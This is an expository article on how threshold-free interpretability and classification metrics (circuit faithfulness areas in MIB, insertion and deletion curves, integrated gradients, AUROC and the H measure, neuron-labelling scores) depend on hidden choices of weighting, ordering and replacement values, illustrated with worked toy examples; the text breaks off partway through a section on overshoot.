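# Hidden settings in threshold-free interpretability metrics: weightings, reference inputs and replacement values

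## How a score can be computed without a threshold, and what must still be chosen

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from an input to an output. Many of its methods assign a number, called an attribution, to each part of the input or the network. This number estimates how much that part contributed to the output. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, or internal components such as attention heads, which carry information between words in a language model.

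To decide which parts matter from a list of attributions, researchers have to pick a cutoff (or threshold) and count every part above it as important. Any particular cutoff is hard to defend, so they often test the list at many cutoffs and average or integrate the results into a threshold-free score. This score doesn't depend on any single cutoff, but researchers must still choose several other settings before they can compute it, such as what to replace a removed part with. Different settings can give different answers about the same network.

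### Five components and two methods

Suppose a small language model has five components, A to E, and must choose between a right and a wrong answer. Its margin, m, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, where a logit is the raw score the model computes before it converts scores into probabilities. With all five components working, m is 6. With all five switched off, m is −4, so the model picks the wrong answer. For simplicity, assume that the components' effects on m add up. A contributes 6, B 4, C 3, D 2 and E −5, so E lowers the margin.

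Two methods estimate these contributions, both poorly. Method 1 gives A 0.9, D 0.7, C 0.5, E 0.4 and B 0.1. Method 2 gives C 0.9, B 0.8, A 0.6, D 0.3 and E 0.1. To compare them, we take each in turn, keep its top k components, switch off the rest, and record how far the margin rises from −4 (counted as 0) towards 6 (counted as 1).

| k | Method 1 keeps | Share recovered | Method 2 keeps | Share recovered |
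|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | C | 0.3 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.8 | C, B | 0.7 |
| 3 | A, D, C | 1.1 | C, B, A | 1.3 |
| 4 | A, D, C, E | 0.6 | C, B, A, D | 1.5 |
| 5 | all | 1.0 | all | 1.0 |

Method 1 recovers more if the cutoff keeps one or two components, and Method 2 recovers more if it keeps three or four. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing the cutoff.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) score all sizes together in *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because they "do not want the threshold λ to affect comparisons" between methods. They prefer to grade a method on the whole trade-off between keeping few components and keeping the behaviour. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which tests combinations of methods on that benchmark, gives a similar but looser reason, which is to get "a more holistic picture of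 each method".

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and of the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the part that performs a task. Researchers usually test the proposal by ablating, or switching off, everything outside the circuit. Later layers compute with each component's activation (the numbers it passes on), so the researcher must choose a replacement value to overwrite it. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input. If that input is a paired prompt that changes the answer, the procedure is called counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation uses a constant fitted to do the least harm to the model's performance.

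MIB evaluates circuits with paired prompts, replacing a component's value on one prompt with its value on the other. Mueller and colleagues cite the argument that this only sets a component to values it would take on some input, whereas zeroing it or adding noise may give it a value that no input would produce.

The share recovered in the table is what they call faithfulness. For a circuit C, the full network N and the fully ablated network ∅,

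f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. However, f can fall outside this range. If a method leaves out a component that works against the right answer, as Method 2 does until the last step, the circuit outperforms the full model and f rises above 1.

Faithfulness is also only one of several criteria for judging a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds completeness (whether the circuit includes every component the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether it is as small as it can be). A circuit may support the task even if the intact model doesn't depend on it because, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, other components may compensate when the circuit is removed.

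Plot f against circuit size and the result is a faithfulness curve. Let k now stand for the proportion of the network's connections that the circuit C_k retains. MIB takes two areas from the curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues defined two scores because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two aims. In some papers, the aim was to find the components that help with the task, and in others it was to find every component with an effect, including harmful ones. Both scores are in current use; for example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both for four model families.

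In the toy network, counting each component as a fifth of the circuit size and joining the points with straight lines gives Method 1 a CPR of 0.72 and a CMD of 0.32, and Method 2 a CPR of 0.86 and a CMD of 0.46. Method 2 therefore wins on CPR and Method 1 on CMD, although neither score uses a threshold. Method 1's win is more secure, because its curve lies closer to 1 at every size from one to four and it would win on CMD however those sizes were weighted. Method 2's win depends on its lead at the larger sizes, so a researcher who gave most of the weight to very small circuits would reverse it.

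### Insertion and deletion curves

The same idea appeared earlier in image classification, where Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for pixel attributions. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the model's probability for its predicted class. Good attributions make the probability drop fast, so a small area under the curve is a good score. The insertion test starts from an image without the information and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

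The two tests are more closely related to the circuit scores than they appear. Removing the top 30 percent of the pixels is the same as keeping the bottom 70 percent, so a deletion score is an insertion score with the pixel ranking reversed and different replacement values for the removed pixels.

### The general form and its open places

All four scores have one form:

score = ∫₀¹ g(model output with the top k kept and the rest set to r) · w(k) dk

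Integrating over k removes the need to choose a single cutoff, but four choices remain: the ordering that determines what "the top k" contains, the replacement value r, the measured output g, and the weighting w, which is the share of the final score that each cutoff contributes.

| Score | Ordering | Replacement value r | Measured output g | Weighting w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | by attribution | activation from a paired prompt | f | equal along circuit size |
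| CMD | by attribution | activation from a paired prompt | distance of f from 1 | equal along circuit size |
| Insertion | highest attribution first | blurred image | class probability | equal along the share of pixels |
| Deletion | lowest attribution first | constant colour | class probability | equal along the share of pixels |

A method's attributions do not determine the ordering, which must be chosen separately. If a third method recovered the toy network's contributions exactly, sorting them with their signs would put E last and give a CPR of 0.98. Sorting them by absolute size would put E second and give a CPR of 0.50. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a competition on MIB that worked only on this step. Its builders discarded connections whose attribution changed sign from sample to sample, reserved a fixed proportion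 of the circuit for the most positive connections, and filled the remainder by absolute size. They also replaced the usual greedy selection with integer programming, which searches for the best whole circuit instead of adding one connection at a time.

Researchers must also choose what it means to keep a component. Many studies keep all of its outgoing connections, including ones the method never selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that this can make a circuit look better than it is, and that keeping only the selected connections is the stricter test.

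Circuit scores use the replacement value r both to fill in activations outside the circuit and to produce the fully ablated model ∅, whose margin appears in the numerator and the denominator of f. Changing r therefore changes the curve and the scale on which it is measured.

Mueller and colleagues chose the difference between two logits for g, based on earlier experiments, and concede that no choice is perfect. Even with the logits fixed, g can be defined in more than one way, as in CPR and CMD. *Query Circuits* (2025) defines another measure by clipping the distance inside the CMD integral and reversing it so that higher is better.

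The weighting is the easiest of the four to overlook because an ordinary area doesn't show one explicitly. Its weighting is w(k) = 1, which counts equal lengths of the horizontal axis equally, but researchers must still choose what that axis measures. MIB counts a retained component as all of its outgoing connections. Methods that select whole components do poorly there, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the many connections each component adds. Rescaling the axis can also change which curve ranks higher. *Slaying the Hydra* compares a curve that rises early with one that rises late and overshoots 1. CPR and CMD both rank the late curve higher, while a score that the paper averages over the logarithm of circuit size ranks the early one higher. In practice, researchers measure f at only a few sizes (ten in MIB) and interpolate, so the spacing of those sizes also affects the weighting.

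### A different integral: integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is easy to confuse with the scores above because it also avoids an awkward choice by integrating, but it produces attributions rather than grading them. It integrates over position on a path from a reference input, often a black image, to the actual input. At each point, the method takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes, and it adds these gradients up along the path. On the usual straight path, all pixels change together from their reference values to their final values, so the method never keeps one pixel while removing another.

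The method therefore requires choosing a reference input, a path, and a weight along the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that, for a given reference, the attributions add up to the same total along any suitably smooth path, but how that total is divided among the pixels depends on the path.

The weight given to each gradient is a less familiar choice. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, observe that the standard method counts every gradient equally, even on parts of the path where the output has stopped changing. An earlier variant, Left-IG, cuts the path off once the output has reached 90 percent of its final value, so gradients before the cutoff get a weight of one and those after it get zero. Their method multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point. The three methods can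 return different attributions even with the same reference and path.

The two integrals can also be nested. EAP-IG-inputs, the method that did best on average in MIB, estimates the importance of each connection with a five-step version of integrated gradients, and the benchmark then scores the resulting ordering with CPR and CMD. The settings of the inner integral therefore affect the outer score through the ordering.

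### Hidden and declared settings

Every one of these scores needs settings, so having them is not a fault, but readers need to be able to find out what they were. A setting is declared if the author states it along with the result, and hidden if the author chose it without reporting it or left it at a software default that nobody mentions. Sarpong and Commey make much the same distinction for integrated gradients and related methods. They consider dependence on the reference input correct behaviour, and see a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as canonical. Their ten-item reporting checklist includes the reference, the meaning of an absent feature, and the path with its number of steps. They leave circuits out of their survey, but the same rule applies there.

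Petsiuk and colleagues state that they used a blurred image for insertion and a constant colour for deletion, and they give a reason for each. One reason for the blur is that it "gives higher scores for all methods", and readers can judge that reason for themselves. The choice of an all-zero reference input in integrated gradients, by contrast, often goes undeclared. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is the default in many implementations, so a user can adopt it without noticing that there was a choice.

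A paper can also declare a setting only partly. MIB lists all its circuit sizes, but readers have to work out how much weight each size carries in the final area.

Reported scores can sometimes reveal a setting that a paper does not label. For any single faithfulness curve, CMD must be at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, because deviations above and below 1 can cancel in CPR but not in CMD. Yet Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for EAP-IG-inputs on one task with the model Gemma-2 2B. A curve with that CPR would need a CMD of at least about 2.2. The two scores must therefore come from different circuits, although the tables list them under one method name. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators sorted connections by signed attribution for CPR and by absolute attribution for CMD. That would be sensible, given what each score is for, but it would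 mean that the tables differ in two settings rather than one.

### Four grades of change

Changing a setting can have a trivial or serious effect on the result, so it helps to name the degrees of severity.

The mildest effect of changing a setting is that the scores shift. If blurring raises the insertion score of every method, a score of 0.7 from one paper and 0.6 from another may not be comparable, but comparisons within each paper could still hold.

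Next, the ranking changes, meaning that at least two methods swap places. Such a swap is a rank reversal if only the setting has changed. The size of the numerical shift is a poor guide to whether the order changes. Doubling every score preserves the order, while a shift of 0.01 can reorder methods that score 0.02 and 0.03, as several in the MIB competition do on CMD.

In the third grade, the best-scoring method changes, and so does the advice a practitioner would take away. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, the highest CPR that Arad and colleagues list is 1.87, for NAP-IG, which selects whole components. Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.33 for the same method, far worse than the best value of 0.09. The ordering probably changed as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of g, but someone who saw only one of the two scores would misjudge how the method does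 on the other.

The most serious change is to a claim about the model. Researchers use attributions to claim that a network performs a task by means of certain components, or that it recognised a dog by the ears, and a setting can change what such a claim is about. In one of MIB's tasks, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. If the paired prompt replaces one of the names with a random one, then, as Mueller and colleagues note, the circuit explains how the model picks the correct name over a random name, not how it produces the correct name in the first place. This fourth kind of change can occur without the third, because one method can rank first under every setting and still produce a different circuit each time.

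## Why an average over all cutoffs needs a weighting

Papers often describe an average over cutoffs as uniform or report an area under a curve, which is equivalent. "Uniform" is meaningful only for a named axis, because researchers can place cutoffs along several axes, and equal steps along one are unequal steps along another.

### One curve on several axes

Suppose one researcher takes the area under a faithfulness curve f(k), with k the proportion of components kept. A second researcher plots the same curve against u = φ(k), where φ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and takes the area on that plot. Since du = φ′(k) dk,

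∫₀¹ f du = ∫₀¹ f(k) φ′(k) dk.

The second researcher's uniform average is, on the first researcher's axis, an average with the weighting w(k) = φ′(k). Conversely, any positive weighting that adds up to 1 is uniform on the axis u = φ(k), where φ(k) is the weighting's running total up to k. Calling a weighting uniform is therefore not enough to justify it.

A logarithmic axis that starts at a smallest size k₀ has the weighting w(k) = 1/(k ln(1/k₀)), which gives every tenfold increase in size the same share. Circuits that keep 0.1% to 1% of the components then count as much as circuits that keep 10% to 100%, whereas on a linear axis the larger range counts a hundred times as much. k₀ is also a setting, because a logarithmic axis cannot start at zero.

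Rank and number kept are the same axis if every ranked part counts as one. They differ when a researcher ranks whole components but measures size in connections, as MIB does for methods that select components. A component with fifty outgoing connections then adds one to the rank and fifty to the size.

Sliding the cutoff evenly through the attribution values gives yet another weighting. In the toy network of five components, Method 1's attributions were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. As the cutoff slides from 1 to 0, the method keeps four components for 0.3 of the way (between 0.4 and 0.1) but three components for only 0.1 of it. The average share recovered is 0.67, compared with 0.82 for a plain average over the five sizes. Squaring Method 1's attributions doesn't change the order of the components or any of the circuits, but it lowers the sliding-cutoff average to 0.58. An average that is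 uniform in attribution depends on how each method spaces its attributions, so two methods under comparison get different weightings.

### When the weighting cannot change the ranking

Often the choice of axis makes no difference to which method wins. Suppose method A's curve is nowhere below method B's, so that f_A(k) ≥ f_B(k) at every k. For any weighting w(k) ≥ 0,

∫ f_A(k) w(k) dk − ∫ f_B(k) w(k) dk = ∫ [f_A(k) − f_B(k)] w(k) dk ≥ 0,

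because the expression under the last integral is never negative. No weighting can put B ahead. The most it can do is produce a tie, by giving no weight to the sizes at which the curves differ.

Changing the weighting alone can reverse the ranking of two methods only if their curves cross. If A is higher over one range of sizes and B over another, a researcher can rank either method first by concentrating the weight on the sizes where it is higher.

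The proof holds only if both methods have the same weighting. Suppose method A recovers 0.5 with small circuits and 0.9 with large ones, while method B recovers 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose also that the cutoff moves evenly through the attribution values, and that the spacing of those values puts 90% of A's weight on small circuits and 90% of B's on large ones. A then averages 0.54 and B averages 0.76, so B scores higher even though A is better at both sizes.

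The rule applies to whatever quantity the score averages, so two methods can cross on CPR and not on CMD.

### Two curves that cross

Let method A have a faithfulness of 0.7 at every size short of the full network. Method B has 0.1 as long as it keeps fewer than 10% of the components, and 1.0 from there on. (At full size both must equal 1 by definition, but a single point adds nothing to an area.)

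On a linear axis, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.91. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, two of the three tenfold steps lie below 10%. B therefore scores 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 1.0 = 0.40, while A still scores 0.70.

In general, if W is the share of the weight on sizes below 10%, B scores 1 − 0.9W. The two methods tie at W = 1/3, so which one scores higher depends only on whether the axis puts W above or below 1/3.

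| Axis | Weight below 10% | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Square root of size | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Logarithm, from 1% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Logarithm, from 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

On a logarithmic axis, the starting point alone can determine whether B wins. Starting at about 3.2% produces a tie, and starting higher makes B the winner.

Both answers are valid because they suit different uses. In a network of 10,000 components, the linear axis gives 90% of its weight to circuits of more than 1,000 components. That suits someone who wants to remove the useless tenth of a model. Someone who wants to examine a circuit component by component needs one that works with only a few dozen components, and B fails at that size.

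### The area under the ROC curve

Statisticians have argued about a hidden weighting of this kind in the most widely used threshold-free score of all. A classifier gives each case a score, and a user calls a case positive if its score exceeds a cutoff t. The true-positive rate, TPR(t), is the share of the real positives that exceed t, and the false-positive rate, FPR(t), is the share of the real negatives that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second for every t, and the area under it is

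AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR).

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The formula also shows that the weighting is uniform along the false-positive axis. Each equal step along that axis lets through the same number of negatives, however many positives come with them. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, objects that the area spreads weight over every operating point of a classifier, although anyone using the classifier must choose one.

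### Hand's objection and the H measure

A sharper objection dates from 2009, when Hand argued that AUROC is incoherent as a measure of performance. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, restate the argument in terms of what errors cost. Let a false positive cost c and a missed positive cost 1 − c, and let π be the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. The expected loss at cutoff t is

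L(c, t) = c(1 − π)·FPR(t) + (1 − c)π·(1 − TPR(t)).

For a given c, a sensible user picks the cutoff with the smallest loss. Let p be the proportion of positives among cases with the same score. Calling these cases positive adds a loss of c for each negative and avoids a loss of 1 − c for each positive, so it reduces the total loss if p > c. If p rises with the score, the best cutoff for c is the score at which p = c. Every cutoff is then the best one for a particular value of c.

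Suppose we draw a case at random, use its score as the cutoff, and assign the misclassification cost for which that cutoff is best. The average loss is then 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC). Ranking classifiers by AUROC is therefore equivalent to ranking them by expected loss, with costs distributed as p is distributed over the population. But p comes from the classifier, so two classifiers for the same disease would be evaluated under different distributions of the cost of a missed diagnosis. Hand argues that this cost belongs to the problem and can't depend on which classifier someone is testing.

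Two classifiers can have the same AUROC but different implied weightings over costs, as in this example with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Classifier X has two scores and gives the high one to 82% of the positives and 18% of the negatives. Classifier Y has three scores. It gives the top score to 40% of the positives and no negatives, the bottom score to 40% of the negatives and no positives, and the middle score to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.82. For X, the implied costs are 0.18 and 0.82, with half the weight on each. For Y, 60% of the weight is on c = 0.5 and the rest is on 0 and 1. At equal costs, X misclassifies 18% of cases and Y misclassifies 30%. If a false positive costs 0.18 and a missed positive costs 0.82, Y has the smaller loss.

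Hand's remedy, the H measure, keeps the best cutoff T(c) for each cost but makes the researcher fix one weighting of costs for every classifier on the problem. It builds on the loss

L = ∫₀¹ L(c, T(c)) w(c) dc.

Hand first proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution as a common standard for w. Beta distributions are curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters that set where the weight peaks and how narrowly. Beta(2,2) peaks where both kinds of error cost the same, which was a poor fit for users with rare positives. One correspondent had a prevalence of 2.4% and another of 0.032%. With equal costs and so few positives, calling everything negative loses very little. In credit-card fraud, a false alarm costs about as much as a phone call, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars.

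Hand and Anagnostopoulos therefore proposed Beta(π + 1, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π. If there is one fraud per thousand legitimate transactions, missing a fraud at that peak costs a thousand times as much as a false alarm. But the peak is very broad. At a prevalence of 1%, the average c is about 0.34 and only about a tenth of the weight lies below 0.05, so most of the score still comes from values of c at which a missed positive costs less than twenty times as much as a false alarm. For balanced classes, the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is flatter than the Beta(2, 2) their paper claims.

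A larger value of a third parameter would narrow the peak, but someone has to choose that value too. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the choice of w is ultimately arbitrary. They recommend reporting the H measure twice, once with the standard weighting and once with a weighting based on the researcher's knowledge of the costs.

### A different rule for choosing the cutoff

Hand's derivation assumes that users always find the best cutoff for their costs. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, drop that assumption because users may not fully know their costs, and the best cutoff on the data at hand may not be the best on new data. They consider a simpler "rate-driven" rule, under which the share of cases the user calls positive equals the share of the cost that falls on missed positives. If a missed positive costs 0.3 and a false alarm 0.7, the user calls the top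 30% of cases positive.

They then let the cost be uniform between 0 and 1 for every classifier. With balanced classes the expected loss is

(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/12,

on a scale that doubles Hand's. Classifiers with a higher AUROC have a lower expected loss, under one distribution of costs that doesn't depend on the classifier. A version of the formula with different constants holds for unbalanced classes.

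Under this rule, even a perfect ranking loses 1/12. Suppose a missed positive accounts for a quarter of the cost. The rule then calls only the top quarter of the ranking positive and misses half the positives, although a cutoff in the middle would make no errors. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that the user of a perfect ranker would do best to ignore the costs and always split the ranking in the middle.

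The two results don't contradict each other. Hand has shown that AUROC implies classifier-dependent costs if users choose the best cutoff for each cost. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have shown that it implies uniform costs if users follow the rate-driven rule. That rescues AUROC from the charge of incoherence in general, but it doesn't show that many people choose cutoffs by that rule, or should. For the two classifiers above, the readings give these losses on Hand's scale:

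| Distribution of costs | Choice of cutoff | Loss of X | Loss of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by each classifier's scores (AUROC, on Hand's reading) | best for each cost | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Beta(2,2), as in the first H measure | best for each cost | 0.085 | 0.094 |
| Uniform | best for each cost | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| Uniform (AUROC, on the other reading) | rate-driven | 0.087 | 0.087 |

By the dominance rule, AUROC and the H measure can rank two classifiers in opposite orders only if their ROC curves cross, as those of X and Y do. If one curve is nowhere below another, then for every cutoff on the lower curve, the higher curve has one with the same false positive rate and at least as high a true positive rate. The higher curve's minimum loss is therefore no greater at any misclassification cost, and its AUROC is no smaller.

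A user can also treat a classifier's scores as probabilities and call a case positive when its score exceeds c. Averaging the loss over uniformly distributed costs gives half the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that this rule matches the rate-driven rule if the scores are evenly spaced, which links the Brier score to AUROC.

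In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) include the weighting in the formula and ask medical users to choose it. They suggest Beta(2,8) or Beta(3,15) if missing a disease is generally worse than treating a healthy patient. Both peak at c = 1/8, where a missed case is seven times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, but Beta(3,15) is narrower and suits a population in which the relative harm of the two errors varies less. Their example is cancer surgery, where a young patient might reasonably accept an operation at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%. The spread of the weighting here represents real differences between patients as well as the analyst's uncertainty.

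### Does a neuron detect a concept?

Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they label neurons. They use a neuron's activation on each image as its score, treat the images that contain some concept as positives, and measure how well the scores separate the positives from the other images.

Let the concept appear in 1% of images. At some cutoff, the neuron fires on 90% of the images with the concept and 5% of those without it. On the ROC plot the point lies close to the top left corner, and two straight lines through it enclose an area of 0.925. But in 10,000 images the neuron fires on 90 of the 100 that contain the concept and on 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Precision, the share of firings that are correct, is 90/585, or about 15%. The general formula is

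precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

With the same two rates and a prevalence of 50%, precision would be 95%. AUROC would not change, because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

The weighting explains why it is so easy to get a high AUROC. If a neuron fires on one image in a hundred, as often as the concept occurs, its false-positive rate is at most about 1%. Cutoffs at least that strict get only about 1% of the weight in AUROC. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over recall (another name for the true-positive rate), so it differs from AUROC in both the quantity averaged and the axis it is averaged over.

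Suppose a second neuron, P, responds most strongly to 50 of the 100 images with the concept and ranks all other images at random. P's AUROC is 0.75, well below the 0.925 of Q, the neuron just described. But P has the higher AUPRC, at about 0.52 against about 0.14 for Q, if Q's activation is the same every time it fires. The two metrics can rank the neurons differently only if the ROC curves cross, and here P's curve is higher only at false-positive rates below 2.9%.

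Precision, however, depends on how common the concept is. A neuron that responds at random has an AUROC of 0.5 for any concept, but its precision equals the concept's prevalence in the test images. Precision-based scores for a common and a rare concept are therefore hard to compare, and the mix of test images becomes a setting.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a labelling method based on AUROC. It searches for the concept, or combination of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, that gives a neuron the highest AUROC. Because AUROC is equivalent to a standard statistical test, INVERT can also report whether a match could be due to chance. It needs only labelled images, not outlines of the objects in them, and *CoSy* (2024) lists this among INVERT's advantages.

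Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output neurons of image classifiers, whose concepts are known, and compared it with Network Dissection, an earlier method that measures how far a neuron's active region overlaps with the outlined object. INVERT identified the right class for 73% to 87% of the neurons in three ImageNet models, against 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The methods were close or tied on two segmentation models. The ImageNet comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, however, because Network Dissection had to use outlines made from bounding boxes.

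Inside the networks, Bykov and colleagues found that a single narrow class usually had the highest AUROC. They attribute this to the imbalance between images with and without a concept, which their standard procedure ignores, so they added a setting α, the smallest fraction of images that a label may cover. For one ResNet18 neuron, the loosest of three limits gave the label "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUROC of 0.96. Raising α to 1% gave a label built from public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUROC of 0.82, so the choice of α changes what the researcher claims the neuron detects.

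An AUROC of 0.96 also doesn't guarantee high precision. The narrower label covers three classes, or 150 of the 50,000 test images. The AUROC would be the same if about 2,000 other images activated the neuron more strongly than any of those 150, and precision would then be at most 7% at any cutoff. The neuron's actual precision may be much higher, but we can't tell from the AUROC alone.

### A comparison of 18 metrics

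In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested this weakness and those of 17 other metrics. They start with a neuron that fires only on pets. They define precision as how often the neuron fires when the concept is present, and on that metric the label "dog" scores as well as "pet". They define recall as how often the concept is present when the neuron fires, and on that metric "animal" scores as well as "pet". A usable metric should score "pet" above both.

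Their missing-labels test makes a correct label too narrow by deleting a random half of its positives. Their extra-labels test makes it too broad by adding random positives until there are twice as many. A metric passes a test if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real neurons in eight set-ups, including vision models and two sizes of GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly and fire on between 50% and 0.01% of inputs.

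In a separate test, Oikarinen and colleagues use neurons whose concept is known. They score every pairing of a neuron with a label and measure how well the metric ranks the correct pairings first, again using the area under a precision–recall curve. The table gives the share of neurons whose score fell, first for real neurons and then for simulated ones. It then gives the average result of the known-concept test over ten set-ups, with the average rank among 17 entries.

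| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, neuron predicts concept (as in INVERT) | 53% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 0.76 (10.9) |
| AUPRC, neuron predicts concept | 99% / 100% | 96% / 90% | 0.69 (9.3) |
| AUROC, concept predicts neuron | 95% / 100% | 59% / 60% | 0.77 (11.0) |
| AUPRC, concept predicts neuron | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 0.84 (3.9) |
| F1-score | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.81 (6.7) |
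| Correlation | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.88 (1.6) |

INVERT's score, an AUROC, fails the missing-labels test, which is consistent with the narrow labels that Bykov and colleagues observed. For a simulated neuron that fires on a share γ of inputs, deleting half the labels lowers the score by γ/(2(2 − γ)). That is 0.17 at γ = 50%, 0.0025 at 1% and 0.00025 at 0.1%, the frequency of a single ImageNet class. The deleted positives become negatives that the neuron fires on, but when γ is small they are a tiny share of all negatives. AUPRC computed in the same direction drops by about 0.5 at every frequency.

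The results of these tests also depend on settings. The 60% figure means that the metric passed at three of five simulated frequencies, so a different list of frequencies would give a different percentage. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the smallest drop that counts from 0.001 to 0.0001 on one vision model, the share of neurons passing under INVERT's score rose from 21% to 78%. The verdict stays the same after both changes, because the researchers require a pass at every frequency and the drop shrinks towards zero as concepts get rarer. On a bird dataset where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, INVERT's score passed both tests on every neuron.

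The case for precision-based scores is less clear than the label tests suggest. The version of AUPRC that passes outright treats the concept as the predictor. A yes-or-no concept has only one real cutoff, so this version is hardly an average over cutoffs, and the researcher must first choose an activation level above which the neuron counts as active. The version that averages over the neuron's cutoffs fails narrowly, on simulated neurons that fire half the time. On known concepts, it also has a lower average score than INVERT's AUROC, though a better average rank. Much of the lower average comes from a set-up that added 400 neurons for broader categories, where it scored 0.11 and AUROC scored 0.81. This is probably because chance-level precision is higher for broad concepts.

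Correlation between activation and concept did best overall and needs no cutoff. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the known-concept results come mostly from output neurons, which may differ from those deeper in a network. They also warn that passing the label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric.

Even without cutoffs, the choice of inputs can introduce a weighting. To save labelling costs, some researchers compute the correlation on a sample drawn half from the inputs that activate the neuron most and half at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random, the share of real neurons passing the extra-labels test fell from nearly 100% to 60%, and the known-concept result fell from 0.88 to 0.66. They note that researchers could avoid this failure with the same cheaper sampling if they corrected for how often each kind of input was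 drawn.

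## Which circuit sizes dominate the area under a faithfulness curve

MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and computes the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The weight of each size is half the distance between its two neighbours or, for the smallest and largest sizes, half the distance to the only neighbour. The ten sizes are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is computed on a linear one, so the weights are very unequal. The last column of the table gives the weights in the circuit recognition score (CRS), a logarithmic alternative discussed below.

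| Circuit size (share of connections) | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight in CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.091 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.106 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.106 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.091 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.106 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.106 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.106 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.091 |

The three largest circuit sizes account for 85% of CPR and CMD, and the six sizes up to 5% together account for about 7%. The measurement at 50% alone accounts for 40% of the score.

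The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so a quarter of the score is the same for every method. A method that recovers nothing until the last connection is restored gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues report exactly these values for random circuits on GPT-2, and similar ones on their other models. A logarithmic axis would have given about 0.05 and 0.95, so the published results confirm that the axis is linear.

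Even the score of a method that recovers nothing depends on which circuit sizes MIB measures. If MIB also measured faithfulness at 80%, the full model's weight would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, and this method's CMD would rise from 0.75 to 0.90.

A low CMD is also weak evidence about small circuits. The four sizes up to 1% have a total weight of 0.014. A method could therefore recover nothing at any of them, match the model perfectly from 2% upwards, and still have a CMD that rounds to 0.01. The best methods on MIB's name-completion task score between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model. Scores that low guarantee good circuits at 20% and 50%, but a circuit of a few hundred connections could still fail.

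### Overshoot

CPR and CMD use the same weights, but CPR rewards overshoot (faithfulness above 1) without limit, while CMD penalises it as much as an equal shortfall. Two other scores use different rules: the clipped distance from *Query Circuits*, and CRS, which caps faithfulness at 1 so that overshoot neither helps nor hurts. The table shows what a circuit contributes at one size under each rule, with CMD reversed so that higher is better and the distance assumed to be clipped at 1.

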